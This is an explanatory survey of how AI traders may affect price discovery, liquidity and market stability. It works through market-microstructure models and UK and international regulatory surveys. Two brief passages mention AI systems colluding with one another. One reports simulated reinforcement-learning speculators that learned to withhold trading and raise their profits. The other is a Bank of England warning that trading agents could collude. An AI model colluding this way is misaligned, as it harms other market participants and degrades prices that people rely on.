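# Price discovery and human participation in markets dominated by AI traders

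## How a market finds a price, and what an AI trader is

A financial market lets people buy or sell an asset without a long search for someone who wants the opposite trade, and it produces a price that anyone can look up. O'Hara (2003), in *Liquidity and Price Discovery*, calls these functions liquidity and price discovery, and criticizes standard theories of asset prices for assuming both problems away. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. Price discovery is how trading brings what people know about an asset into its price.

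For most of the history of exchanges, people did the trading that sets prices. Programs now place a large part of the orders on the big exchanges. Earlier programs followed rules that a person wrote, but a growing number are AI traders, which use a model trained on data to decide what to buy and sell. If many AI traders come from similar models and data, they may make the same choices, and the same mistakes, at the same time. Economists and regulators want to know how that would affect prices, the people who trade with AI traders, and the stability of markets. Nobody has yet shown a real market in which similar AI traders do most of the trading, so the evidence comes from two separate sources: measurements of older automated trading on real exchanges and experiments with AI traders in artificial markets.

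### Orders, spreads and liquidity

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Limit order books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). The book is the list of limit orders that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. A trader who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which takes the best offer on the other side. The bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price that any waiting seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them.

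Gould and colleagues give the example of a small order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. A new limit order to buy at $1.51 narrows the spread from three cents to two. An order to buy three units immediately uses up everything on sale at $1.53 and raises the best ask to $1.54, while an order for five units raises it to $1.55. How far an order of a given size moves the price is called its price impact. It also raises what the buyer pays. In the SEC's *Understanding Order Types* (2026), a guide from the US securities regulator, an investor orders 1,000 shares quoted at $3.00, gets 500 of them at that price and pays more for the rest.

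Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found that an order's impact on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. They used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They treated a run of market orders in one direction from one trader as a single large order, and measured how far the price moved over the run. On average, an order equal to 1 percent of a day's trading volume moved the price by about 8 percent of a typical daily swing, and an order equal to 4 percent moved it by about 17 percent. Within statistical error, the same curve held for each of 1,293 active traders, whatever their strategy.

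Gould and colleagues repeat the economist Albert Kyle's three-part account of liquidity. In a liquid market, buying and promptly selling again costs little, it takes a large order to move the price, and the price recovers quickly from a random shock. A market can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a one-cent spread is not much use to a pension fund if only a hundred shares are on offer at the quoted price.

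A market maker is a trader who supplies waiting offers by continuously quoting prices both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two. In the old dealer markets, a handful of market makers set the only prices on offer, and Gould and colleagues compare them to ticket touts outside a concert. In an order book, anyone may post a limit order and compete with the market makers.

### Why a market maker charges a spread

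*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that even in a competitive market, a market maker with no operating costs and no profit must charge a spread, because some customers know more than the market maker does. The loss from trading with someone who knows more, or reacts sooner, is called adverse selection.

In their simplest case, an asset is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110. A share m of traders know the value, and they buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. The rest, whom economists call noise traders, trade for unrelated reasons, such as a house purchase or a pension contribution, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker knows m but cannot tell which customers know the value, and must set both the buying and selling price before the next customer arrives.

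Suppose that customer buys. What is the asset worth, given that somebody wanted it? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, needs the chance of a purchase under each value:

- If the value is 110, every informed trader buys and so do half of the others: m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2.
- If the value is 90, no informed trader buys, and half of the others do: (1 − m)/2.

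Since the two values were equally likely to begin with, and the two chances add up to 1, the probability of 110 after a purchase is simply (1 + m)/2. The expected value is then

110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m.

A market maker who sells for less than 100 + 10m loses money on average, and one who asks for more loses the customer to a rival, so the ask is 100 + 10m. The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of 100 − 10m, so the spread is 20m. When a fifth of traders are informed (m = 0.2), the quotes are 98 and 102, a spread of 4. When half are informed (m = 0.5), they are 95 and 105, a spread of 10.

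Uninformed customers lose what informed customers gain. With a hundred customers and m = 0.2, the twenty informed ones gain 8 each, or 160 in total, by buying the asset for 102 when it is worth 110 or selling it for 98 when it is worth 90. The eighty uninformed ones pay the same prices for an asset worth 100 on average, or sell it at those prices, so they lose an average of 2 each, also 160 in total. The market maker breaks even. At m = 0.5, the fifty uninformed customers lose an average of 5 each, or 250 in total.

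In exchange, they get a price that moves toward the asset's true value. After one purchase at m = 0.2, the market maker puts the chance of 110 at 60 percent and quotes about 100 and 103.85. A second purchase raises the estimate again. When the asset is worth 110, purchases outnumber sales, so the quotes climb, and the spread shrinks as the market maker becomes more certain. This is price discovery in its simplest form. Its speed depends heavily on m. To become 99 percent sure of the true value, the market maker needs on average about 230 trades if a tenth of traders are informed, 60 if a fifth are and 10 if half are. Glosten and Milgrom give a general rule for small m: doubling the informed share roughly doubles the initial spread and cuts the time to discovery to about a quarter.

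The example assumes that uninformed people trade at any price, but real people can choose not to trade. If there are too many informed traders, or they know too much, there may be no pair of quotes that lets the market maker break even, and trading stops. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a stoppage sustains itself, because the trades that would have revealed the information no longer happen.

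The model leaves out a lot. Real spreads also cover staff, equipment and the risk of holding stock, and market makers aren't given the value of m. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, a 2008 review, notes that the model's spread shrinks exponentially fast as trades arrive, whereas observed spreads shrink slowly. The direction of the effect still holds, and the question of who pays remains.

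Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders include not only insiders but also people who are "particularly skillful in processing public information". A program that interprets a company report better than its rivals, or a thousandth of a second sooner, can therefore cause the market maker the same kind of loss as an insider.

### Three questions inside the word "efficient"

Economists still use the definition in Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Fama cared about this because firms and investors use prices to decide where to put resources, which is also why prices matter to people who never trade. Competition among traders moves information into prices. If a sign that an asset will do well is not yet reflected in its price, traders buy the asset and push the price up until it is no longer a bargain.

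The definition cannot be literally true, because gathering information costs money and nobody would pay to learn what the price already reflects. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns. Even in this version, "efficient" covers at least two questions, and practitioners have added another.

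One question about market efficiency is whether prices absorb public news quickly. Researchers test this with event studies, which track a price around an announcement, and Fama judged that the results mostly supported efficiency.

Whether prices contain private information is a separate question. Such information could be what an analyst worked out from shipping records or what an executive knows about next quarter. Fama found that corporate insiders held information that prices did not fully reflect, and that the evidence on professional fund managers was unclear. Price informativeness, meaning how well a price predicts what the asset will pay, depends largely on whether prices contain private information.

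Traders and fund managers often call a market "efficient" just because it is cheap to trade in, meaning that its spreads are small. *Intra-day Equity Price Prediction using Deep Learning* (2019) uses the word in that sense.

The three tests can give very different results for the 90-or-110 asset. With no informed traders, the spread is zero, so trading is free, and the price jumps to the true value as soon as an official announcement reveals it. The market is perfect by two of the three tests, but until the announcement the price stays at 100 and carries no information about which value is the true one. When half the traders are informed, trading is expensive, but about ten trades bring the price close to the true value.

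Real markets show signs of the same split. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, examined 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock over three months) of US market data. Algorithmic trading, in which a program places the orders, usually goes with prices that adjust more efficiently. But Weller found that the amount of information in prices ahead of scheduled company disclosures fell by 9 to 13 percent for each standard deviation of additional algorithmic activity. Claims that machines made markets "more efficient" therefore need to specify whether they refer to how well prices adjust or to how much information prices contain before it is disclosed.

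Informativeness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Fundamental value, what an asset is worth given the payments it will make, cannot be observed directly. Judging a price wrong requires a model of the right price, and if the two disagree, the model may be wrong instead. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem and expects it to always prevent precise conclusions. Artificial markets avoid it because the experimenter decides what the asset pays, but they have to use small stakes and simple assets.

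### Four kinds of automated trader

"Algorithmic trading" covers programs that have little in common except that no person places their orders. There are four kinds to distinguish, though one program can belong to more than one.

A fixed-rule program follows written instructions, such as selling a large holding in small pieces before the close, or buying whenever a price drops below a set level. It does not change its rule in response to results. Laboratory studies can have such programs trade alongside people. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, replaced some of the human traders in their markets with programs that reacted faster to public news. Programs that posted limit orders raised the total gains from trade but captured the increase themselves, so the human traders were no better off.

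High-frequency traders are defined by their speed, reacting within milliseconds or less, and may choose their orders using a written rule or a learned prediction. Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that by the late 2000s such firms had taken over market making on most trading venues. Nearly everything that researchers have measured on real exchanges, and most of what official crash reports describe, concerns high-frequency and fixed-rule trading. The data surely include some learned models, but it is hard to say how many because exchange records show how quickly orders arrive and disappear, not what kind of program chose them.

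Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a score for the result (for a trader, usually profit), and adjusts itself so that actions with high scores become more likely. Over many rounds it develops a strategy that no one wrote. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, from 2018, applies the method to posting bids and asks. The main evidence on how several of these programs behave together comes from simulations. Aldridge describes simulated speculators that learned, without communicating or being told to collude, to hold back from trading on what they knew. Their profits rose, and prices became less informative.

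A language-model trader runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It takes in text, such as news stories, company filings or a description of the market so far, and produces a decision to buy, sell or wait. It can act on situations its developers never anticipated, as long as someone can describe them in words. Almost all the evidence on these traders comes from laboratory and simulated markets. Applying it to a stock exchange is an inference, and so is applying the record of high-frequency trading to language models, since a fast program with a narrow rule may fail quite differently from a slower one that interprets the news.

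AI traders are only those programs whose decisions come from a learned model. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs bid at random, banning only trades at a loss, and found that their auctions captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as auctions among people. Most of those gains seemed to come from the rules of the market. Aldridge observes that this result depends on the random bidders' errors being independent, so that one program's bad bid does not come with many others like it. Older theory did not have to consider programs that learned from similar data or run on the same underlying model. Such programs may share their errors, which a market may handle badly even if it copes well with random ones.

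## How much trading machines do, by official counts and surveys

Shared errors among AI traders matter to a market only if those traders do much of its trading. Regulators publish figures on how much trading is done by computer programs, and they survey firms about their use of AI. Even together, these sources don't show how much trading AI does, because the trading figures don't separate learned models from fixed rules and the surveys count firms instead of trades.

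### What the trading shares count

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines such things as whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. High-frequency trading is a subset that the law identifies by fast connections and heavy message traffic, such as an average of at least two messages a second in a single share.

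Estimates of high-frequency trading can nearly double depending on how it is defined. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, studied trading during May 2013 in 100 shares from nine countries, including Britain. When ESMA counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, they accounted for 24 percent of the value traded. When it counted any firm that changed or cancelled its fastest tenth of orders in a share within a tenth of a second, the figure was 43 percent. The second method also includes the fast trading desks of large banks.

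Other countries' figures use different definitions, so they can't be combined to rank countries or show a trend. The SEC reported in 2010 that high-frequency trading was typically estimated at half of US share volume or more, but that the term had no clear definition. China's securities regulator said in 2023 that investors using program trading, in which a computer generates or places the orders, accounted for about 29 percent of share turnover while holding only about 5 percent of the market's tradable value. India's regulator, SEBI, counts any order that comes from automated execution logic. Its best-known figure is a share of profits. In the year to March 2024, algorithms earned 97 percent of foreign investors' profits in equity derivatives and 96 percent of the profits of firms trading their own money.

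These counts and surveys don't measure AI either. If a pension fund sells a million shares through a program that releases a few thousand every five minutes, the whole sale counts as algorithmic, even though a person decided to sell and the program uses no machine learning. But a trade doesn't count if a fund manager asks a language model which of two shares to buy and then types in the order for the one it picks.

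European transaction reports come closer, since firms must give one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that carried it out. But the code identifies an algorithm without showing how it works. Even with a field marked "AI", some cases would be hard to classify, such as a hand-written rule that acts on a forecast from a machine-learning model.

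### What firms report about their own use

The most detailed survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of UK financial firms and markets. Participation was voluntary. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the survey's definition of AI included ordinary machine learning, generative AI and AI agents, which are systems that take actions toward a goal on their own.

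DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey answered by 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, 86 percent of which used AI. That figure is a poor measure of AI trading, since the largest group of systems, about 31 percent, worked in operations and IT. Only 105 firms answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. Of these, 80 percent had deployed agents to support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that could act within set rules, 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions only, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to in the coming year.

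The survey had 105 responses, so 2 percent is two firms and 9 percent is nine. Those nine could account for a lot of trading if one is a large market maker, or almost none if all are small. The survey also leaves out trading firms that UK regulators do not supervise, which the Bank looks at separately through meetings with market participants.

Some of the biggest financial firms do keep people in charge of trading. Citing a *Financial Times* report, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, drew the same conclusion from the survey.

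These answers concern autonomous agents, a narrower group than AI traders. A fast market-making program that sets its quotes from a learned price forecast is an AI trader, but its firm may consider it ordinary quantitative trading and leave it out when asked about agents. So the survey is decent evidence that few regulated UK firms let language-model agents trade freely, but it gives no upper limit on the share of trading that learned models already decide.

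Survey estimates of AI adoption depend on which firms answer as well as what they are asked. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports the previous round of the Bank and FCA survey, put adoption at 75 percent. Across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so a sample with more large firms will show more adoption. The rise from 75 percent in that round to 86 percent in the next is also uncertain, because the regulators changed the survey's scope and different firms replied.

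The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial institutions, technology vendors and public authorities in 151 jurisdictions. Its headline result, as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, is that 52 percent of the industry is adopting agentic AI, including firms that are only experimenting. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* puts the share past the pilot stage at about 21 percent. Neither figure is specific to trading, so a bank whose agent sorts customer emails counts the same as a fund whose agent buys shares.

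International bodies have mostly described the uses and risks of AI without measuring them. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published a survey of its members on how firms in their markets used AI. Algorithmic trading was among the common answers, which shows that it exists in many countries but not how much of it there is. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across the major economies, reported in October 2025 that national authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and had trouble comparing data. Its next report, in June 2026, called on firms to build safeguards against AI-related risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

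### Agents in ordinary investors' accounts

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers use outside AI agents of their choice to trade through their accounts.

The adoption surveys are likely to miss this because they cover agents deployed by financial firms, and here the agent belongs to the customer. Its orders are also likely to look to the exchange like any others from the same broker.

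Some UK institutions, by contrast, have restricted outside automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). When a customer's agent makes a bad trade, it is unclear who is liable and who should compensate the customer. The firm also has to establish which system placed the order, for whom and with what authority.

The FCA's *The Mills Review*, on the long-term impact of AI on retail finance, expects people to move from making occasional decisions themselves toward using services that run continuously on their behalf. That would change the noise traders in the Glosten and Milgrom model, who cover the market maker's losses to informed traders. If a million customers use agents built on a few models, their orders may no longer be independent, and a market maker could face many sell orders at once from people who have no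 private information.

### How few companies supply the technology

How similar those agents would be depends partly on how many companies supply them. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 UK survey, outside companies provided 39 percent of all AI systems and 53 percent of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of reported cloud and computing relationships. Firms know these outside systems less well than their own. 凤凰网 adds that only 24 percent claimed a deep understanding of them, while 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

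The 79 percent figure is about computing, not how alike firms' decisions are. Two funds can rent servers from the same company and still take opposite positions. Their shared risk is an outage or a faulty update that stops both at once. Correlated behaviour is more likely to come from a shared model, because two funds that give the same model the same news may get the same advice. The closest official figure on shared models is older. In the 2024 survey, as FIN reports, the top three companies accounted for 44 percent of reported model providers, compared with 73 percent for cloud and 33 percent for data. Models were much less concentrated than cloud services then, but generative AI has since spread and now makes up 56 percent of reported systems.

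Two firms that use the same model may still trade differently, because they may give it different data and instructions or use it only to write code. The survey records who buys from whom, but not whether the buyers take the same side of a trade.

Regulators also worry about outages. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers increases operational risk. The UK has a legal regime for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, which could include AI providers. By April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any company.

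### What supervisors conclude

Supervisors have said for more than a year that AI trading does not yet pose a risk to the financial system as a whole, while their warnings about the near future have become more pointed.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for such risks in the UK. Jonathan Hall, one of its external members, asked in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, whether AI could harm financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding, in which traders crowd into the same position, as something to watch (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Six months later Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the same committee that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would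 present systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She added that the risks would probably grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to deploy more of it.

Breeden's June speech to central bankers, *Agents of change*, was mostly about how fast AI is improving. Breeden said that the length of software task the latest models could complete had doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that advances in the spring of 2026 had surprised the Bank. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports the speech's warning about trading, that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might need new rules.

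According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, because they find it hard to predict what a model will do and to test it for changing market conditions. The Bank expects firms to rely on AI more directly if it starts to beat older models in their own tests, which could lead to correlated behaviour. This account is plausible, and it implies that firms' caution could fade quickly, since it rests on test results and not on any rule against AI trading.

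In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later the FPC still judged that agentic AI had limited use in systemically important functions, Business Quarter reports. The committee added that agents could cause trouble even if each one did what its owner intended, for example by moving deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to respond.

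In the November 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, the committee said that hedge funds that used borrowed money and followed similar strategies had probably added to a rise in French government bond yields that year when they cut their positions. Traders can therefore move together without AI, and if they do so in future, order records alone will not show whether they were running the same model. The July report left open the policy question of whether regulators can see enough of what AI trading systems do collectively to contain it.

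## What theory says prices reveal when machines do the analysis

Official figures don't separate AI trading from other trading, so they can't be used to measure its effect on prices. Economists can use models to work out what would happen if machines made analysis cheap. More traders would know more, but whether prices would become more informative depends on which kind of analysis gets cheaper and on who is reading the price.

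### Why some inefficiency has to remain

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) proved that prices cannot reflect everything traders know as long as information costs money. In the model, a risky asset's payoff has two parts. Traders can pay a cost c to learn one part, but nobody can learn the other in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and payoffs are related, so they expect a high payoff when the price is high.

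The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose the price reveals everything the informed traders know. Any one of them could stop paying c, read the information off the price and do just as well. All of them can see this, so nobody pays.
2. If nobody pays, the price contains no information. A single trader who pays c can now buy when the payoff is going to be high and sell when it is going to be low. Unless c is very large, this is worth doing, so somebody pays.
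3. Once somebody pays, the price reveals what they know, and the argument returns to step 1. The market has no state in which everyone is content with their choice.

If the supply of an asset varies at random, which has the same effect as noise traders, an uninformed trader who sees the price rise can't tell whether others have learned good news or fewer units are for sale. The price therefore reveals only part of what informed traders know, which leaves them enough of an advantage to cover the cost of their information. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

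They also worked out how large the advantage has to be. Measure a trader's uncertainty by the variance of the payoff, which is the average squared error of the best forecast, and let a stand for how much traders dislike risk. When some traders pay for information and others don't, the market settles where

(variance for a trader who sees only the price) ÷ (variance for an informed trader) = e^(2ac).

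If a × c is 0.1, the ratio is 1.22, so a trader who only watches the price faces 22 percent more variance than one who pays for research. If the cost of research halves, the extra variance falls to about 10.5 percent. When the learnable and unlearnable parts of the payoff have equal variance, halving the cost also raises the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part from 0.78 to 0.89. In its simplest form, the optimistic case for AI is that research gets cheaper, more traders do it and prices reveal more.

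The same formula does not include the amount of noise trading, so in this model noise does not affect how informative prices are. More noise makes research more profitable, and just enough extra traders take it up to leave the price as informative as before. If AI agents stopped ordinary investors from trading at random, prices would not become more informative, because research would earn less and fewer traders would do it.

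When the cost of information, c, is low enough, everyone buys it, and then everyone has the same beliefs and hardly any reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets whose prices reveal a lot are likely to be thin. Their informed traders all learn the same thing, which is an extreme version of many AI traders running on one model. Real traders would still trade, though probably less than before, because they differ in what they hold and how much risk they can take.

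### Cheap signals that arrive early

Grossman and Stiglitz treat information as a single product with a single price. In practice, analysis comes in stages, with a quick, rough version before a careful one. Dugast and Foucault (2017), in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, showed that this sequence can reverse the optimistic result.

The model's asset pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Soon after some news, a data vendor sells a rough signal, such as a buy or sell recommendation from a program that scans the text. The signal is sometimes genuine and otherwise pure noise. One period later, another vendor sells a checked signal. Its buyers also learn whether the rough signal was genuine.

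If rough signals become cheaper, more speculators buy them, so the price is more likely to move early. Speculators who wait for the checked signal then earn less if the rough signal was genuine, because the price has already moved part of the way to the asset's true value. If it was noise, they can make money by pushing the price back. When rough signals are genuine more than about 29 percent of the time, the loss always outweighs the gain, so fewer speculators pay for the checked signal.

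In one of Dugast and Foucault's examples, rough signals are genuine 75 percent of the time. Price informativeness runs from 0, for a price that reveals nothing, to 0.25, for a price that equals the payoff. When rough signals are too expensive for anyone to buy, the final price's informativeness is 0.17. As they get cheaper, the early price becomes more informative and the final price less so, until at a certain cost the market for checked signals collapses and nobody does the checking. Even when rough signals are free, the final price reaches only 0.14. Dugast and Foucault note that this is consistent with Weller's finding that prices contained less information ahead of company disclosures when algorithmic trading was heavier, though that correlation has other possible explanations.

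Programs that skim headlines make rough signals cheaper. Dugast and Foucault assumed that checked signals needed human work, but a language model that reads the notes to a company's accounts overnight might make those cheaper too. In their model, cheaper checked signals make the final price more informative or leave it unchanged. If both costs fall, the result depends on which falls further and on how reliable the rough signals are.

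*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) reaches a different conclusion from the same two economists' 2017 result. In its model, asset managers search through data for patterns that predict payoffs. More data improves the best patterns and always makes prices more informative, even though some managers search less hard and average performance can fall. The 2017 result depends on cheap signals getting into the price before better ones are ready, so its pessimistic conclusion doesn't follow where data mainly improves the best available forecast.

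### Studying other traders instead of companies

A trader with a powerful computer can study other traders' orders instead of companies. In *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019), investors divide a growing capacity to process data between learning about a company's future dividends and learning about demand, meaning which orders come from noise traders.

Demand data are valuable even though they contain no information about the company. An investor who knows that a fund is selling only because its clients want their money back can buy from it at a low price. The investor can also subtract the sale's effect from the price movement to see more clearly what informed traders think.

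The model has three phases. When technology is poor, nearly everyone studies companies, because prices contain little private knowledge to extract. As technology improves, the study of orders grows rapidly and reinforces itself, because the more investors extract information from the price and trade on it, the more informative the price becomes and the more there is to extract. Research on companies falls during this phase even though total capacity is rising. Eventually the two kinds of analysis grow at the same rate.

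Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted the model to S&P 500 companies from 1985 to 2015, with data processing growing by about 20 percent a year. Price informativeness kept rising even as company research shrank, because investors who read orders well also learn more about dividends. By the end of the simulation, nearly all the accuracy of dividend forecasts came from demand data. But some investors must still study companies, because information has to get into the price before others can extract it.

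Liquidity improved much less than one would expect in a market full of traders ready to take the other side of uninformed orders. This is because a share's value today depends partly on its price tomorrow. If tomorrow's traders have better data, tomorrow's price will react more sharply to news that nobody can know today. That makes the share riskier to hold now, so traders want a bigger price change before they absorb an order.

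The calibration is an illustration, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that technology improves equally for both kinds of analysis. When Farboodi and Veldkamp let the study of orders improve faster, company research fell further, and they say that stagnating market efficiency would be consistent with this scenario. Their evidence that the shift has happened is suggestive at best. Hedge funds that describe their strategy as fundamental have managed less money since 2000, and between 2004 and 2016 Google searches for "order flow" roughly tripled while searches for "fundamental analysis" fell by about half.

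### Private clues and public records

Farboodi and Veldkamp's measure counts anything that makes a price a better guide to dividends, including both unpublished facts and conclusions drawn from public facts. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates the two.

Shimao gives the example of two investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong. The other uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both may make money and move the share price, but only the first has added a fact that was not already public.

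In the model, every investor sees the same public record and also has a private clue about the asset, which contains some error. A more capable AI extracts more from the record. Investors then decide how much to hold, given the payoff they expect and the risk. If the clue improves by one unit, an investor's holding rises by

β / (γv).

Here β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast of the payoff, v is the variance that remains after using the clue, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Better AI lowers β, because an investor who can already infer strong sales from published data learns less from the supplier. It also lowers v, and an investor who faces less risk takes a larger position. The lower β weakens the investor's response to the clue and the lower v strengthens it, so the net effect isn't obvious.

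A calculation with Shimao's formulas shows when the effect of β dominates. Suppose γ and the variance of the clue's error are both 1. Before the investor uses the clue, their uncertainty about the learnable part of the payoff has a variance of 1, which a stronger AI cuts to 0.5. The payoff also has an unlearnable part, which depends on events that haven't happened yet and has a variance of either 1 or 0.

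| Unlearnable variance | AI | Variance before the clue | β | v | Response to the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weaker | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | stronger | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | weaker | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | stronger | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

With unlearnable variance, β falls by a third but v falls by only a ninth, because analysis cannot remove most of the remaining risk. The response therefore drops from 0.33 to 0.25. Without unlearnable variance, β and v shrink in proportion. The investor trusts the clue less but bets more heavily on each forecast, so the response stays at 1. Real assets always have some unlearnable risk, so the first case applies to them.

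The effect on prices is larger than the effect on individual trades. The clues' errors cancel out across many investors, so the price reflects the sum of their responses, blurred by random buying and selling. Shimao measures how clearly the price shows private information by the price's precision, which is proportional to the square of the total response. In the example, precision would fall to 56 percent of its old level if every investor got the stronger AI, and to about 77 percent if only half did.

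Shimao proves that, under two conditions, better AI never raises this precision when investors first deploy it, and lowers precision whenever their forecasts improve. The clues must concern the same thing that drives the payoff, and the AI must give clues the same weight in all circumstances. The result can fail without the second condition. In Shimao's counterexample, a better AI responds less to clues after ordinary public announcements and more after unusually large ones. Its forecasts improve, and average precision rises by about 40 percent.

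In a market that meets the conditions, Shimao calculates that precision falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first use it. It reaches 2.07 after everyone has retrained their models on the new prices, a total decline of about 16 percent. In one of Shimao's examples, much of the extra loss from retraining comes from investors who have not upgraded, as their old models adjust to prices that other investors' AI has changed.

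### What a price passes on

A price that contains fewer new facts can still be more useful to somebody. Shimao shows this by splitting what an observer learns from a price. Let θ be the economic condition that everyone is trying to estimate and p the price. Let F be what a modest program can work out from public records, and U what a powerful program can work out from the same records, including everything in F. Writing I for the reduction in uncertainty,

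I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)].

The left side is what someone with the modest program learns from the price. The first term on the right is what someone who has already done the powerful analysis learns from it, which can only be information from outside that analysis, such as private clues. The bracket compares how much the modest observer would learn from the powerful analysis before and after seeing the price. If they would learn less afterwards, the price has already conveyed some of the analysis. The equation is true by definition, and the bracket can be negative, so establishing which way each term moves requires a model of trading.

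In Shimao's numerical market, the new information in prices fell by about 13 percent as advanced AI spread, while what an observer with limited tools learned from the price rose by about 36 percent. Shimao then trained neural networks to forecast and trade in a simulated market and measured how much seeing the current price improved forecasts of the dividend. As more traders adopted the stronger AI, this improvement grew by 12.4 percent for an observer with limited tools and shrank by 6.8 percent for one with advanced tools.

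Under Shimao's assumptions, upgrading to better AI is worth only what it adds beyond the price and the investor's own clue, so its value falls when competitors' trades have already put the same analysis into the price. In the numerical market the benefit fell from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money. In the neural markets it fell from 0.0213 to 0.0119, or by 44 percent. An arms race in which every trader must keep buying stronger models is therefore not inevitable. But Shimao chooses the share of upgraded traders and includes no cost for upgrading, so the model doesn't predict where adoption would stop.

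The neural network results are averages of three training runs, measured after six rounds of retraining. They held up with more training and with new samples, but when the networks retrained on fresh data each round, some of their settings kept drifting. Shimao therefore presents the results as describing the market after a given number of rounds, not its final state.

Investors in Shimao's model get their clues for free, so the model leaves out Grossman and Stiglitz's starting problem, which is that someone has to pay for private research such as a trip to a supplier. Their formula also gives the most that a trader would pay for a clue. In the worked example with unlearnable risk, that is about 0.14 with the weaker AI and 0.06 with the stronger one, so a clue that cost 0.10 would be worth buying only before the upgrade. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, researchers would then drop out until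 an informed trader's advantage over a price-watcher was again large enough to justify the cost. As long as anyone still did research, price-watchers would end up exactly as uncertain as before, because free analysis of public records would have replaced an equal amount of private research. Neither paper draws this conclusion, and it depends on all the simplifications of both.

### Tests with real earnings and language models

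Shimao looked for the same patterns outside simulated markets. One test used US data to predict how far companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. A limited statistical model used a short public history, and a richer one used longer histories and more complex relationships. Across 58,807 company-quarters that the models had not trained on, adding each company's share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced the limited model's squared error by 0.60 percent and the richer model's by 0.14 percent.

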